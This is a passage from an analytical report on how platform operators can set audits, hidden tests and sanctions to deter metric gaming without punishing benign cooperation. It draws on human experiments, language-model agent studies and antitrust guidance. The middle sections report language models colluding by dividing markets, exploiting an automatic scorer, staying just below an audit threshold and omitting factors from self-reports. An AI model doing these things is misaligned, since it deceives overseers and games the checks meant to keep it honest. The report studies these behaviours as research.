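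| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 36.8 | 31.2 |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | 35.3 | 35.3 |

(The earnings before punishment, and the figure of 35.5 for signals that were right 90 per cent of the time, follow from the reported contributions and punishments.)

When signals were right 90 per cent of the time, contributions stayed almost as high as with perfect information, but the cost of punishment cancelled the gain. When signals were right only half the time, participants earned about 4 tokens per round less than those who couldn't punish. Passing the fines on to others would have raised earnings in that treatment to about 35.4 tokens, roughly the level without punishment.

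The gap between groups with perfect and slightly imperfect information widened over time. In the last five rounds, groups with accurate signals achieved 69 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 44 per cent for groups whose signals were right 90 per cent of the time. Groups without punishment achieved 34 to 37 per cent.

Participants punished more often when they were unsure, although Grechenig and colleagues had expected the opposite. They punished in 13 per cent of cases with accurate signals and in 25 per cent with signals that were right half the time. With the less accurate signals, they spent slightly less on each punishment (1.84 points instead of 2.20), but this did not offset the greater frequency.

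The reactions to punishment also explain why errors did so much harm. For each punishment point they received, players who had contributed less than their group's average gave about 0.7 tokens more in the next round, while players who had contributed at least the average gave about 0.5 tokens less. The researchers found no sign that participants took the unreliability of the signals into account. In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, contributors who could see that their own record was wrong reacted less strongly to punishment, but they still tended to contribute less afterwards.

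In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, a false record always showed a contributor as having given nothing, whereas a wrong signal in the Bonn experiment was a random number that often made a full contributor look only moderately selfish. This difference may be one reason why contributions hardly fell in Bonn when 10 per cent of signals were wrong.

Grechenig and colleagues conclude that authorities should require good evidence before they punish, and should perhaps not punish at all when the evidence is poor. They also argue against punishing more mildly when in doubt, which is what their participants did. Their experiment supports the first recommendation better than the second, because it did not vary the strength of punishment.

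### Who punishes, and how reliably

In both experiments the participants punished one another, whereas an operator normally decides alone whom to punish. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (2015), Ambrus and Greiner let group members vote on whether to punish someone. Majority voting led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, whether or not the records contained errors, mainly because it reduced punishment of people who had contributed.

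A single punisher may not be enough to increase cooperation. In *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer, 2016), giving one person the power to punish under noisy information ended the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016), participants could choose between institutions, and the popularity of central punishment depended on how well they could observe one another's contributions and on whether cooperative players were spared punishment.

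Other experiments bear on the choice between more frequent and heavier punishment. Sousa (2010) found that punishment could not sustain cooperation when it was unlikely to be enforced. In Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, one participant could take money from another, and a third could punish this on uncertain evidence. Potential takers responded strongly to the probability of punishment they expected, but not to the size of the sanction.

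This agrees with the view Becker reported among judges, but Ambrus and Greiner's participants did respond to stronger punishment. They played 50 rounds in fixed groups and could use punishment to establish cooperation, so a stronger penalty may have changed what they expected of one another as well as what they could lose.

### Sanctions that change motives

A sanction can also backfire when it falls only on people who did what it is meant to deter. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections increased, and they remained frequent after the centres dropped the fine.

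One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be punctual, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Economists call this crowding out, because a financial incentive displaces another motive. Gneezy and Rustichini also consider an explanation that needs no change in motives. Parents may not have known how the centre would respond to repeated lateness, and the small fine showed them that the consequences were mild. They would still have known this after the fine ended.

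In *Detrimental Effects of Sanctions on Human Altruism* (2003), Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach reported a similar effect in a laboratory experiment. An investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to return. Investors stated how much they wanted back, and some could also threaten a fine if the trustee returned less. Trustees returned the most when an investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to, and the least when the investor made the threat. Fehr and Rockenbach suggest that people see a selfish threat as unfair and a choice not to threaten as a sign of trust.

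Daniel Houser and colleagues tested this interpretation in *When Punishment Fails* (2008) by comparing threats from investors with threats imposed at random. Trustees reacted the same way to both, which is hard to explain by resentment of the investor. When the requested amount was large compared with the fine, most threatened trustees returned nothing. When it was small, they typically returned what the investor had asked for. The threat seems to have led trustees to compare the fine with the requested amount, and keeping the money was the better choice when the fine was too small.

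These explanations have different implications for a platform. A company that feels no obligation to be honest cannot lose that motive, but it can still learn from a small fine that the operator tolerates gaming. In a hospital consortium, staff may check data out of professional duty, and a fine for mislabelled scans could lead their managers to treat checking as an expense to weigh against the fine. The risk is greatest when the fine is below the minimum sanction, because the client then loses one reason to be honest without gaining an adequate financial one. Grechenig and colleagues mention a related argument that disrespectful treatment by tax authorities erodes people's willingness to pay and that taxpayers should get the benefit of the doubt.

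### Language models that can punish one another

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of experiment with AI agents. Seven copies of a language model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In every round, each agent first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or take three away from it. The agents saw one another's contributions accurately but couldn't communicate.

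| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders (contributed 5 or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make agents less cooperative. The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because the models also differ in many other ways. When o3-mini's reasoning effort was raised from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6, although more of its agents were free riders at the highest setting. The models tested are also older, and current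 ones may behave differently.

The cooperative models rarely punished. People in the experiment that inspired this one used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while Llama-3.3-70B used 0.06 and GPT-4o almost none. The models' high contributions are therefore little evidence about deterrence. This experiment also kept the strength of punishment constant and had no detection errors.

Teo (2026), in the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the public goods game without punishment, people's contributions usually decline over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size. The models also failed to defect in the last round when they knew it was the last. They are therefore poor subjects for testing whether the threat of future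 punishment works, because they respond so little to their position in the game.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, 2025) used a different dilemma, in which agents harvest a shared resource that they can exhaust. The agents learned from the results of harvesting, monitoring and punishing, without being given an explicit formula for their rewards, and could copy successful peers. Models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation, so an arrangement that works with one model may not work with another.

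### Language models under an outside enforcer

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the case of an operator and its clients. Language models ran two competing firms and repeatedly chose how much of each of two goods to produce. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each specialising in one good. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs, and ran 90 markets under each of three regimes.

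The first regime had no rules against collusion. The second added a written prohibition to each firm's instructions. In the third, a program checked the public data for signs of market division and gave suspect firms a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. Firms could return to good standing, and in every round each firm received a notice of its status and the possible penalties.

Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of markets without rules and 5.6 per cent of those with enforcement. The written prohibition alone brought no reliable improvement. This is good evidence that the full system of enforcement reduced collusion, but the notices and the rewards for good behaviour may have contributed as well as the sanctions. The researchers also measured collusion by specialisation and market concentration, which are closely related to the signs the program was designed to detect, so firms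 that learned to coordinate in some other way could have looked competitive.

The paper's condition for deterrence gives the minimum sanction needed when there are no false alarms. Its comparison between regimes does not test how the result changes with detection accuracy or penalty size.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the penalty. The researchers trained a small language model of 1.7 billion parameters with rewards from an automatic scorer that it could learn to exploit. This scorer provided the metric, and two stronger scoring models stood in for welfare. An audit replaced the ordinary reward with the stronger models' score and imposed a fine if the ordinary score was much too high. The researchers adjusted the fine to keep its size multiplied by the audit probability constant. Other models then judged how often the trained model's answers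 were better than its answers before this training.

| Audit probability | Size of the fine | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 0.666 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.672 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.708 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.714 |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones, although most of the improvement came from raising the audit rate from 2 to 5 per cent. A client that cares only about its average payoff would have treated all three combinations of audit rate and fine alike, but the language model did not weigh up a threat in this way. Training adjusted the model after each batch of answers, so a rare, very large fine gave a few answers too much influence on the adjustment. Wang and colleagues consider this part of the explanation, and it would not apply to a hospital reading a contract.

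More frequent audits also gave the model more accurate rewards, which could have improved its answers without any deterrence. To check this, the researchers ran audits at a 5 per cent rate without fines. The share of comparisons won was 0.680, so the fine accounted for most of the gain at that rate. They did not report the same check at 20 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also tried audits that targeted suspicious answers. These achieved the best result, 0.731, but some evidence suggested that the model learned to keep its answers just below the threshold that triggered an audit. The estimate is uncertain because its margin of error includes the possibility of no effect. An organisation that knows the threshold would also have an incentive to stay just below it.

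A well-designed audit rule can fail if agents misunderstand how it affects their payoffs. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models that had to report which factors had influenced an answer. Under one rule, the chance of an audit depended on the report, and leaving factors out had the highest expected payoff. Under the other, the report did not affect the chance of an audit, and telling the truth had the highest expected payoff. When the experimenters listed the expected payoff of each option, the models almost always chose the option with the highest payoff under either rule. When the models had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule, they told the truth much less often. Operators of AI agents may therefore have to state the consequences of gaming explicitly.

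### How far the results apply to organisations

The harm from false alarms also applies to organisations, because it does not depend on anyone feeling unfairly treated. In the experiments with people, contributors also reacted to individual incidents, giving less after being punished. A client company that knew the false-alarm rate would have no reason to react to one more false alarm, but few clients would know the rate precisely, and a wrongful sanction might lead them to raise their estimate.

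Readiness to punish on weak evidence is more specific to people, and an operator can avoid it by setting its rules in advance. It could return if clients can report one another or vote on sanctions, or if the operator's staff decide each case.

None of these experiments locates the cooperation limit. In the public goods games, errors expose ordinary contributions to punishment, and these correspond to honest work on a platform. Participants could not also form partnerships that would help everyone but look suspicious. In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, strong punishment could raise contributions despite false alarms because a free rider was ten times as likely as a contributor to get a bad record. In audit setting B on the hypothetical platform, a gaming client is only about two and a half times as likely as a cooperating client to be flagged.

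An experiment on benign cooperation would have to offer participants this third choice and vary the size of the penalty and how often the partnership triggers a false alarm. It would also have to let participants leave the group. Those who must stay for all 50 rounds cannot respond to harsh enforcement by leaving, as a client could by taking its data elsewhere.

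## Setting audits and sanctions in practice

The payoff formulas imply that an operator should first adjust what it rewards, then what its audits test, and then how hard it punishes. Better rewards reduce the gain from gaming, so a smaller sanction can deter it. Better tests then direct that sanction at gaming instead of benign cooperation. Nobody appears to have tried the whole sequence on a working platform, so support for it comes only from the formulas and from separate tests of its parts.

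In Kim and colleagues' eight-step checklist, operators set the sanction in step four and design the hidden tests in step five. New tests change the exposure of every behaviour, so an operator that followed this order would have to recalculate the sanction.

### Aligning the reward with welfare

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical platform starts paying for accuracy on rare conditions as well as common ones, and this cuts the gain from gaming from 10 to 5. The minimum sanction also halves. The cooperation limit, which is the gain from cooperating divided by the extra exposure it brings, stays the same.

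| Audit setting | Minimum sanction, gain of 10 | Minimum sanction, gain of 5 | Cooperation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 12.5 | 80 |
| B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 16 |
| C | 13.3 | 6.7 | 8 |

Setting C had no workable range but now has a narrow one. At a sanction of 7, a client can expect 1.1 per round from cooperation, 0.6 from honest work and 0.35 from gaming.

Kim and colleagues tested a better-aligned metric on Fashion-MNIST by mixing accuracy on the neglected tail classes into the public score, again with 30 per cent of clients gaming.

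| Weight of tail classes in the metric | Change in metric due to gaming | Welfare, all honest | Welfare, 30% gaming | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.047 | 0.892 | 0.840 | 0.052 |
| 30% | +0.018 | 0.886 | 0.847 | 0.039 |
| 60% | −0.002 | 0.880 | 0.851 | 0.029 |

At a weight of 60 per cent, gaming no longer raised the metric, so clients rewarded by that metric would have had little reason to game. The smaller welfare loss is weaker evidence, because about half of the improvement came from lower welfare in the honest runs, and a change of metric should not affect how honest clients train. That part may be random variation, and the rest could be too.

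Alignment also requires test data on the rare conditions, and some effects on patients become visible only long after the operator has paid the clients.

### Adding hidden tests

Kim and colleagues propose splitting the score M into a public part and a private part:

$$M = \rho\, M_{\text{public}} + (1-\rho)\, M_{\text{private}}$$

The private part of the score comes from hidden or randomly drawn tests, and ρ is the weight of the public part. The paper proves that lowering ρ cannot give clients more room to manipulate the score, as long as clients can change the private part only by changing welfare. This condition is hard to meet, because a hidden test of common conditions would reward the same gaming as the public one, and a client that sees its exact private score every round may gradually work out what the test contains. The paper therefore suggests publishing scores late or in broad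 bands.

Hidden tests can also improve audits. The three hospitals that share calibration data may trigger a similarity test, but they should still do well on hidden scans of rare conditions. Hospitals that had agreed to drop those conditions would do badly. An operator could therefore treat similarity as a reason to run a hidden test and impose a sanction only if the client fails it.

However, giving hidden tests more weight in the reward worsened the results in the simulation by Kim and colleagues. They lowered the public weight in steps while keeping audits, sanctions and the 30 per cent share of gaming clients fixed.

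| Public weight ρ | Metric | Welfare | Gap | Share taking part | Price of Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0.058 | 67.3% | 0.642 |
| 0.8 | 0.376 | 0.331 | 0.045 | 65.2% | 0.652 |
| 0.6 | 0.358 | 0.325 | 0.033 | 63.8% | 0.658 |
| 0.4 | 0.339 | 0.317 | 0.021 | 62.1% | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | 0.320 | 0.309 | 0.011 | 60.3% | 0.675 |

Both the metric and welfare fell, and the gap between them almost closed only because the metric fell faster. An operator that judged its hidden tests by this gap would have thought the tests were working.

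The loss of welfare seems to come from clients leaving. Welfare divided by participation is about 0.51 in every row, so the two fell together. Rewards in the simulator rise with the metric, so reducing its inflation also lowers pay, and honest clients may leave along with the others. An operator could try to avoid this by raising the pay per point of the metric when it introduces hidden tests, but the simulation did not test this.

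The simulation also leaves out deterrence, the main benefit of hidden tests, because its gaming clients never become honest. The results are a good reason to watch participation while introducing hidden tests, but they do not show that the tests fail to deter gaming.

### Raising the sanction last

A heavier sanction increases the harm from any errors the audit makes. In setting B, doubling the sanction from 10 to 20 ends cooperation as well as gaming. The same increase may be safe once the operator makes its tests more lenient toward cooperation.

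Since the two limits are uncertain, the operator also has to decide which mistake it would rather risk. Kim and colleagues recommend staying safely above the minimum sanction in regulated, high-stakes services, and safely below the cooperation limit in communities that depend on voluntary participation.

They also suggest switching automatically to a more cautious policy, such as stricter audits or less disclosure of scores, when participation is both falling and volatile and a large group of clients shows linked anomalies. This is risky if false alarms are driving clients away, because stricter audits would then speed up the departures. Benign cooperation can also produce linked anomalies. An operator should find out why clients are leaving before it lets such a rule tighten enforcement.

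### Estimating the two limits

Kim and colleagues suggest measuring the effects of gaming and cooperation in a sandbox, a test copy of the platform. The operator programs some clients to be honest, some to game the metric and some to cooperate, then compares the results. The operator can also get the exposures in the formulas from this trial by running its real audits on these clients and counting the flags.

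Suppose the operator audits each behaviour 200 times in setting B and finds 14 flags for honest work, 64 for cooperation and 164 for gaming. These counts match the true exposures exactly, but the operator does not know that. If the gains of 4 and 10 are known and the audits are independent, the approximate 95 per cent ranges are as follows.

| Audits of each behaviour | Minimum sanction | Cooperation limit |
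|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.3 to 14.6 | 12.4 to 22.7 |
| 2,000 | 13.0 to 13.7 | 14.6 to 17.6 |

After 200 audits, the operator cannot tell whether a workable range exists, but after 2,000 it can be fairly confident that a sanction of 14 is within the range. The cooperation limit is harder to estimate because it depends on a smaller difference in exposure, 0.25 instead of 0.75, so the same sampling error is larger relative to that difference.

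A sandbox covers only the methods of gaming and cooperation that the operator has thought of, so logs from the real platform are a useful check. Kim and colleagues propose comparing periods of suspected gaming with nearby honest periods, which gives a lower bound on the damage. But logs make audits look more sensitive than they are, because they don't identify gaming that nobody detected. Suppose an operator knows of 40 cases of gaming and its audits flagged 36 of them, which suggests a sensitivity of 90 per cent. If another 40 cases went undetected, the true sensitivity is 45 per cent. With a gain of 10 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, this raises the minimum sanction from 11.8 to 25. Thorough checks of randomly chosen clients, including those that nobody suspects, would help to correct the estimate.

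Staged policy changes are a third source of evidence. The operator can raise the sanction for some clients first and see whether they fail fewer hidden tests than the rest. It should compare the clients' behaviour rather than the shared model's accuracy, because all clients affect that model.

The cooperation limit is hard to find this way too. The operator sees fewer failed tests when a sanction stops gaming, but nothing in the records changes when the prospect of false alarms stops two hospitals from starting a partnership. A platform that has had heavy sanctions from its first day may have no record of cooperation, and its operator could easily conclude that the clients weren't interested in working together.

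To check whether enforcement deters partnerships, the operator could promise several randomly chosen groups of clients that, for a year, similarity alone will not lead to a sanction. If partnerships form in these groups and not in others, enforcement has probably been deterring them. Each group has to include potential partners, because a promise to one hospital does little if the hospital it wants to work with is still at risk. Asking clients which projects they decided against is easier but less reliable, since they have a reason to ask for weaker audits.

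Even a good estimate of the limit may protect only some kinds of cooperation. Kim and colleagues define the limit as the sanction at which the last benign form of cooperation stops being worthwhile. If calibration sharing stops being worthwhile at a sanction of 16 and pooled audits at 40, the limit is 40, but a sanction of 30 would already deter calibration sharing.

### Estimates from partial audits and noisy updates

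Auditing every client takes a lot of resources, so Kim and colleagues tested how well an operator can estimate the Price of Gaming from a sample. They ran six patterns of gaming, repeatedly drew random samples of clients and compared the estimates with the true loss. An estimate above 0.05 counted as an alarm.

| Share of clients audited | Typical error of an estimate | Rank correlation with true losses | False alarms | Missed cases |
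|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.022 | 0.771 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 25% | 0.011 | 0.943 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 50% | 0.006 | 0.771 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The typical error is the standard deviation between samples. Larger samples gave steadier estimates. The rank correlation, which measures whether the patterns are in the right order of severity, was highest at 25 per cent, but this is little reason to prefer that share, because with only six patterns, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.943.

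The size of the error matters when an operator acts on a threshold. If the true loss is 0.04 and the errors follow a normal distribution, an audit of 10 per cent of clients would wrongly put the loss above 0.05 about one time in three. Auditing half the clients would reduce this to about one time in twenty. A small sample is therefore adequate for deciding where to look more closely, but it is poor grounds for raising everyone's sanctions. The test also covered only measurement and no client faced a sanction, so it does not show how many audits are needed for deterrence.

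Privacy protection can make measurement harder. A platform may limit the size of each update and add random noise, so that the update reveals less about the data behind it. Kim and colleagues tried two levels of noise with 30 per cent of clients gaming.

| Noise level | Welfare, all honest | Welfare, 30% gaming | Share lost to gaming | Rise in public metric from gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.883 | 0.829 | 6.1% | 0.039 |
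| 0.05 | 0.880 | 0.829 | 5.8% | 0.068 |
| 0.10 | 0.844 | 0.781 | 7.5% | 0.057 |

The paper reports a much larger effect, with the Price of Gaming doubling from 0.055 to 0.110 at the highest noise level. That figure uses a noise-free honest run as its benchmark, so it also includes the accuracy that honest clients lose to noise. The shares in the table compare gaming and honest runs at the same noise level and show only a modest increase.

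Gaming raised the public metric more with noise, which suggests that the minimum sanction could be higher on a platform with strong privacy protection. Noise may also blur the differences that audits look for, but the experiment included no audits. An operator that adds noise on its real platform should therefore also add it in the sandbox before measuring exposures.

### Spending a fixed audit budget

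An operator that can run only a few audits has to choose which clients to examine. Kim and colleagues recommend a greedy method, in which the operator first picks the client whose audit would reduce gaming the most, then the one whose audit would add the largest further reduction, and so on until the budget runs out.

Suppose the operator suspects gaming in six equally important data sources, and auditing a hospital checks every source the hospital uses. Hospital X uses sources 1, 2, 4 and 5, hospital Y uses 1, 2 and 3, and hospital Z uses 4, 5 and 6. With a budget of two audits, the greedy method starts with X, then adds Y or Z, and checks five sources. Auditing Y and Z would check all six.

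The greedy method thus does not always find the best set of audits, but a classical theorem guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best set's benefit. With a budget of B audits, each greedy pick closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap to that benefit, so after B picks at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e.

The guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that an audit adds no more to a large set of audits than to a smaller set within it. Audits of data sources meet this requirement because each source needs checking only once, but audits for collusion may not. Suppose two hospitals have copied each other's updates, and only a comparison of both sets of records would reveal it. Auditing either hospital alone achieves nothing, while auditing both is worth 10. If two other audits are worth 1 each, the greedy method picks those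 and achieves 2 out of a possible 10. An operator that suspects collusion should therefore consider pairs or groups as single candidates for audit.

The theorem also assumes that an extra audit never reduces the total benefit. If false alarms discourage cooperation, an extra audit can do more harm than good, and the 63 per cent guarantee no longer applies once the operator counts this harm. A purely greedy operator is also predictable, so a client that knows it ranks low on the list can game without fear of an audit. It therefore makes sense to reserve part of the budget for random checks.

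### Fixed and adaptive audit rules

An operator could also wait to see what clients report before deciding how often to audit. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies whether this is better than a fixed rule. In its model, people claim benefits by reporting a type, such as an income bracket, and may claim more than they are entitled to. The authority announces either a fixed audit probability for each report or a rule that sets the probabilities based on all the reports it receives. If several equilibria are possible, the model assumes the one that is worst for the authority.

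In one example, half the people are entitled to a payment of 1 and the other half to 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4. If the audit probability is p, a false claim brings 2 − 4p on average, so people entitled to 1 prefer to tell the truth once p exceeds a quarter. Each audit costs 1, and the authority's payoff jumps from about 0.25 just below that threshold to about 1.88 just above it.

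Das and colleagues prove that an adaptive rule can outperform a well-chosen fixed one by at most an arbitrarily small amount. Any adaptive rule leaves people facing particular audit probabilities, which the authority could have announced from the start.

The proof assumes that the authority knows how common each type is, that penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments, and that no single person can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports. The last assumption does not hold for a platform with thirty clients. The theorem also assumes that the authority can buy as many audits as it needs. An operator that cannot carry out enough audits when everyone games the metric cannot keep to the audit probability it announced, so the theorem is weak evidence in favour of a fixed rule for that operator.

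An operator can still change a fixed rule between rounds as it learns. Das and colleagues give a learning method for an authority that doesn't know how common each type is. The method's total shortfall from the best fixed rule grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on the average shortfall per round. But the authority must observe its own payoff after each round, which is hard for an operator that cannot measure welfare.

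The paper also proves that higher penalties never hurt the authority, because the authority can reduce audits in proportion and save money. The proof assumes that audits never accuse an honest person. Das and colleagues leave imperfect audits for future work, so their result doesn't support very heavy sanctions on a platform with false alarms.

Jalota, Tsao and Pavone (2026), in *Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs*, find that a modest audit budget can deter false claims, provided that it grows with the size of the largest group that might collude. If ten of thirty hospitals could act together, the operator would need a larger budget than if only pairs could. The audits in their model never make mistakes, so a real operator has to budget extra for checking doubtful results.

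### Making room for cooperation

An operator with a narrow workable range can widen it by making cooperation less likely to bring a sanction. One method is registration, in which the three hospitals tell the operator before they start who is taking part, what they will share and what they expect to improve. The operator then disregards the similarity between their updates. Another is a second review, in which the operator imposes a sanction only if a separate check confirms the flag.

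The table applies both methods to setting B, using invented exposures. It assumes that gaming clients register too, since they have every reason to.

| Arrangement | Exposure: honest | Exposure: cooperating | Exposure: gaming | Minimum sanction | Cooperation limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting B alone | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 13.3 | 16 |
| Registration, hidden tests continue | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 23.3 | 80 |
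| Registration, hidden tests waived | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 200 | 80 |
| Second review with new evidence | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.738 | 14.2 | 65.6 |
| Second review of the same evidence | 0.063 | 0.288 | 0.738 | 14.8 | 17.8 |

Registration works if the operator continues the hidden tests. If it waives them, gaming clients can use a registered partnership to conceal their gaming, and no sanction deters them without also deterring cooperation. Even with the tests, the operator cannot use the whole range of sanctions, because honest clients without partners leave once the sanction exceeds 28.6.

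The second review helps only if it brings new evidence. In the fourth row, the reviewer has such evidence and confirms 90 per cent of flags against gaming clients but only 30 per cent of those against cooperating clients. In the last row, the reviewer re-examines the same evidence and confirms 90 per cent of all flags. This raises both limits by a ninth, which the operator could have achieved by imposing fewer sanctions.

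Appeals can correct mistaken sanctions, but they have to be cheap as well as fair. Suppose an operator in setting B imposes a fine of 20, an appeal costs a client 2, and 70 per cent of wrongly fined clients get their money back. A false alarm then costs 0.3 × 20 + 2 = 8 on average instead of 20, and cooperation is worthwhile again, with a payoff of 3.4 per round compared with 1.4 for honest work. If an appeal cost 10, as it might for a small hospital without a legal department, cooperation would bring no more than honest work.

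They also conflict with the secrecy of hidden tests. Kim and colleagues recommend restricting access to the exact tests and audit thresholds, but a client cannot contest a result it knows nothing about. An independent reviewer could examine the full evidence and give the client a summary. Lighter first penalties also reduce the harm from an isolated error, but they leave room for occasional gaming.

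### Competition law as an example of an exemption

Competition authorities also have to separate useful cooperation from collusion. In 2000, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on how they assess collaborations between rivals. *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, an article on the legal-commentary website Mondaq, describes a "safety zone" in these guidelines. The agencies would not challenge a collaboration if it and its participants together held no more than 20 per cent of each market it might affect.

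On a platform with thirty equally large hospitals, a similar rule would exempt groups of up to six. But the original limit applies to each market, so an operator that copied the rule would have to apply the limit to each type of data separately. For example, three hospitals that hold all the scans of a rare condition would make up only 10 per cent of the platform but have 100 per cent of the data on that condition.

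The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Mondaq's *DOJ, FTC Seek Public Comment On Restoring Guidelines Governing Competitor Collaborations* reports that they said the text no longer gave reliable guidance on how enforcers judge collaborations between competitors. The guidelines did not address artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing or data sharing.

In February 2026, under a new administration, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement. The Department of Justice's announcement, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*, says many collaborations between competitors are good for the economy and consumers, but warns that some may harm competition. The agencies were still working on the update on 1 July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the new guidance should cover.

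Withdrawing the guidelines left companies less sure how the agencies would treat them, though it did not make any collaboration illegal. Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance* suggests that the lack of guidance may be deterring useful collaborations. This is plausible, but the article does not count abandoned projects, which would be hard to count for the same reason that an operator cannot see partnerships that never start.

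The main objection to an exemption is that colluders can use it too. AI companies have asked for antitrust exemptions so they can agree on limits to AI development. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. An agreement to release new systems more slowly could make them safer, but it could also spare the companies from competing, and the agreement might look the same in both cases.

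In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* asked contributors whether such cooperation needs special protection or whether existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored agreements. A platform operator has a similar choice between exempting groups in advance and reviewing each case after a flag. Advance exemption gives honest partners more certainty but also gives colluders more to exploit. An operator with good hidden tests can risk exempting more groups, because it can still discover that a registered partnership is lowering welfare and withdraw the exemption.
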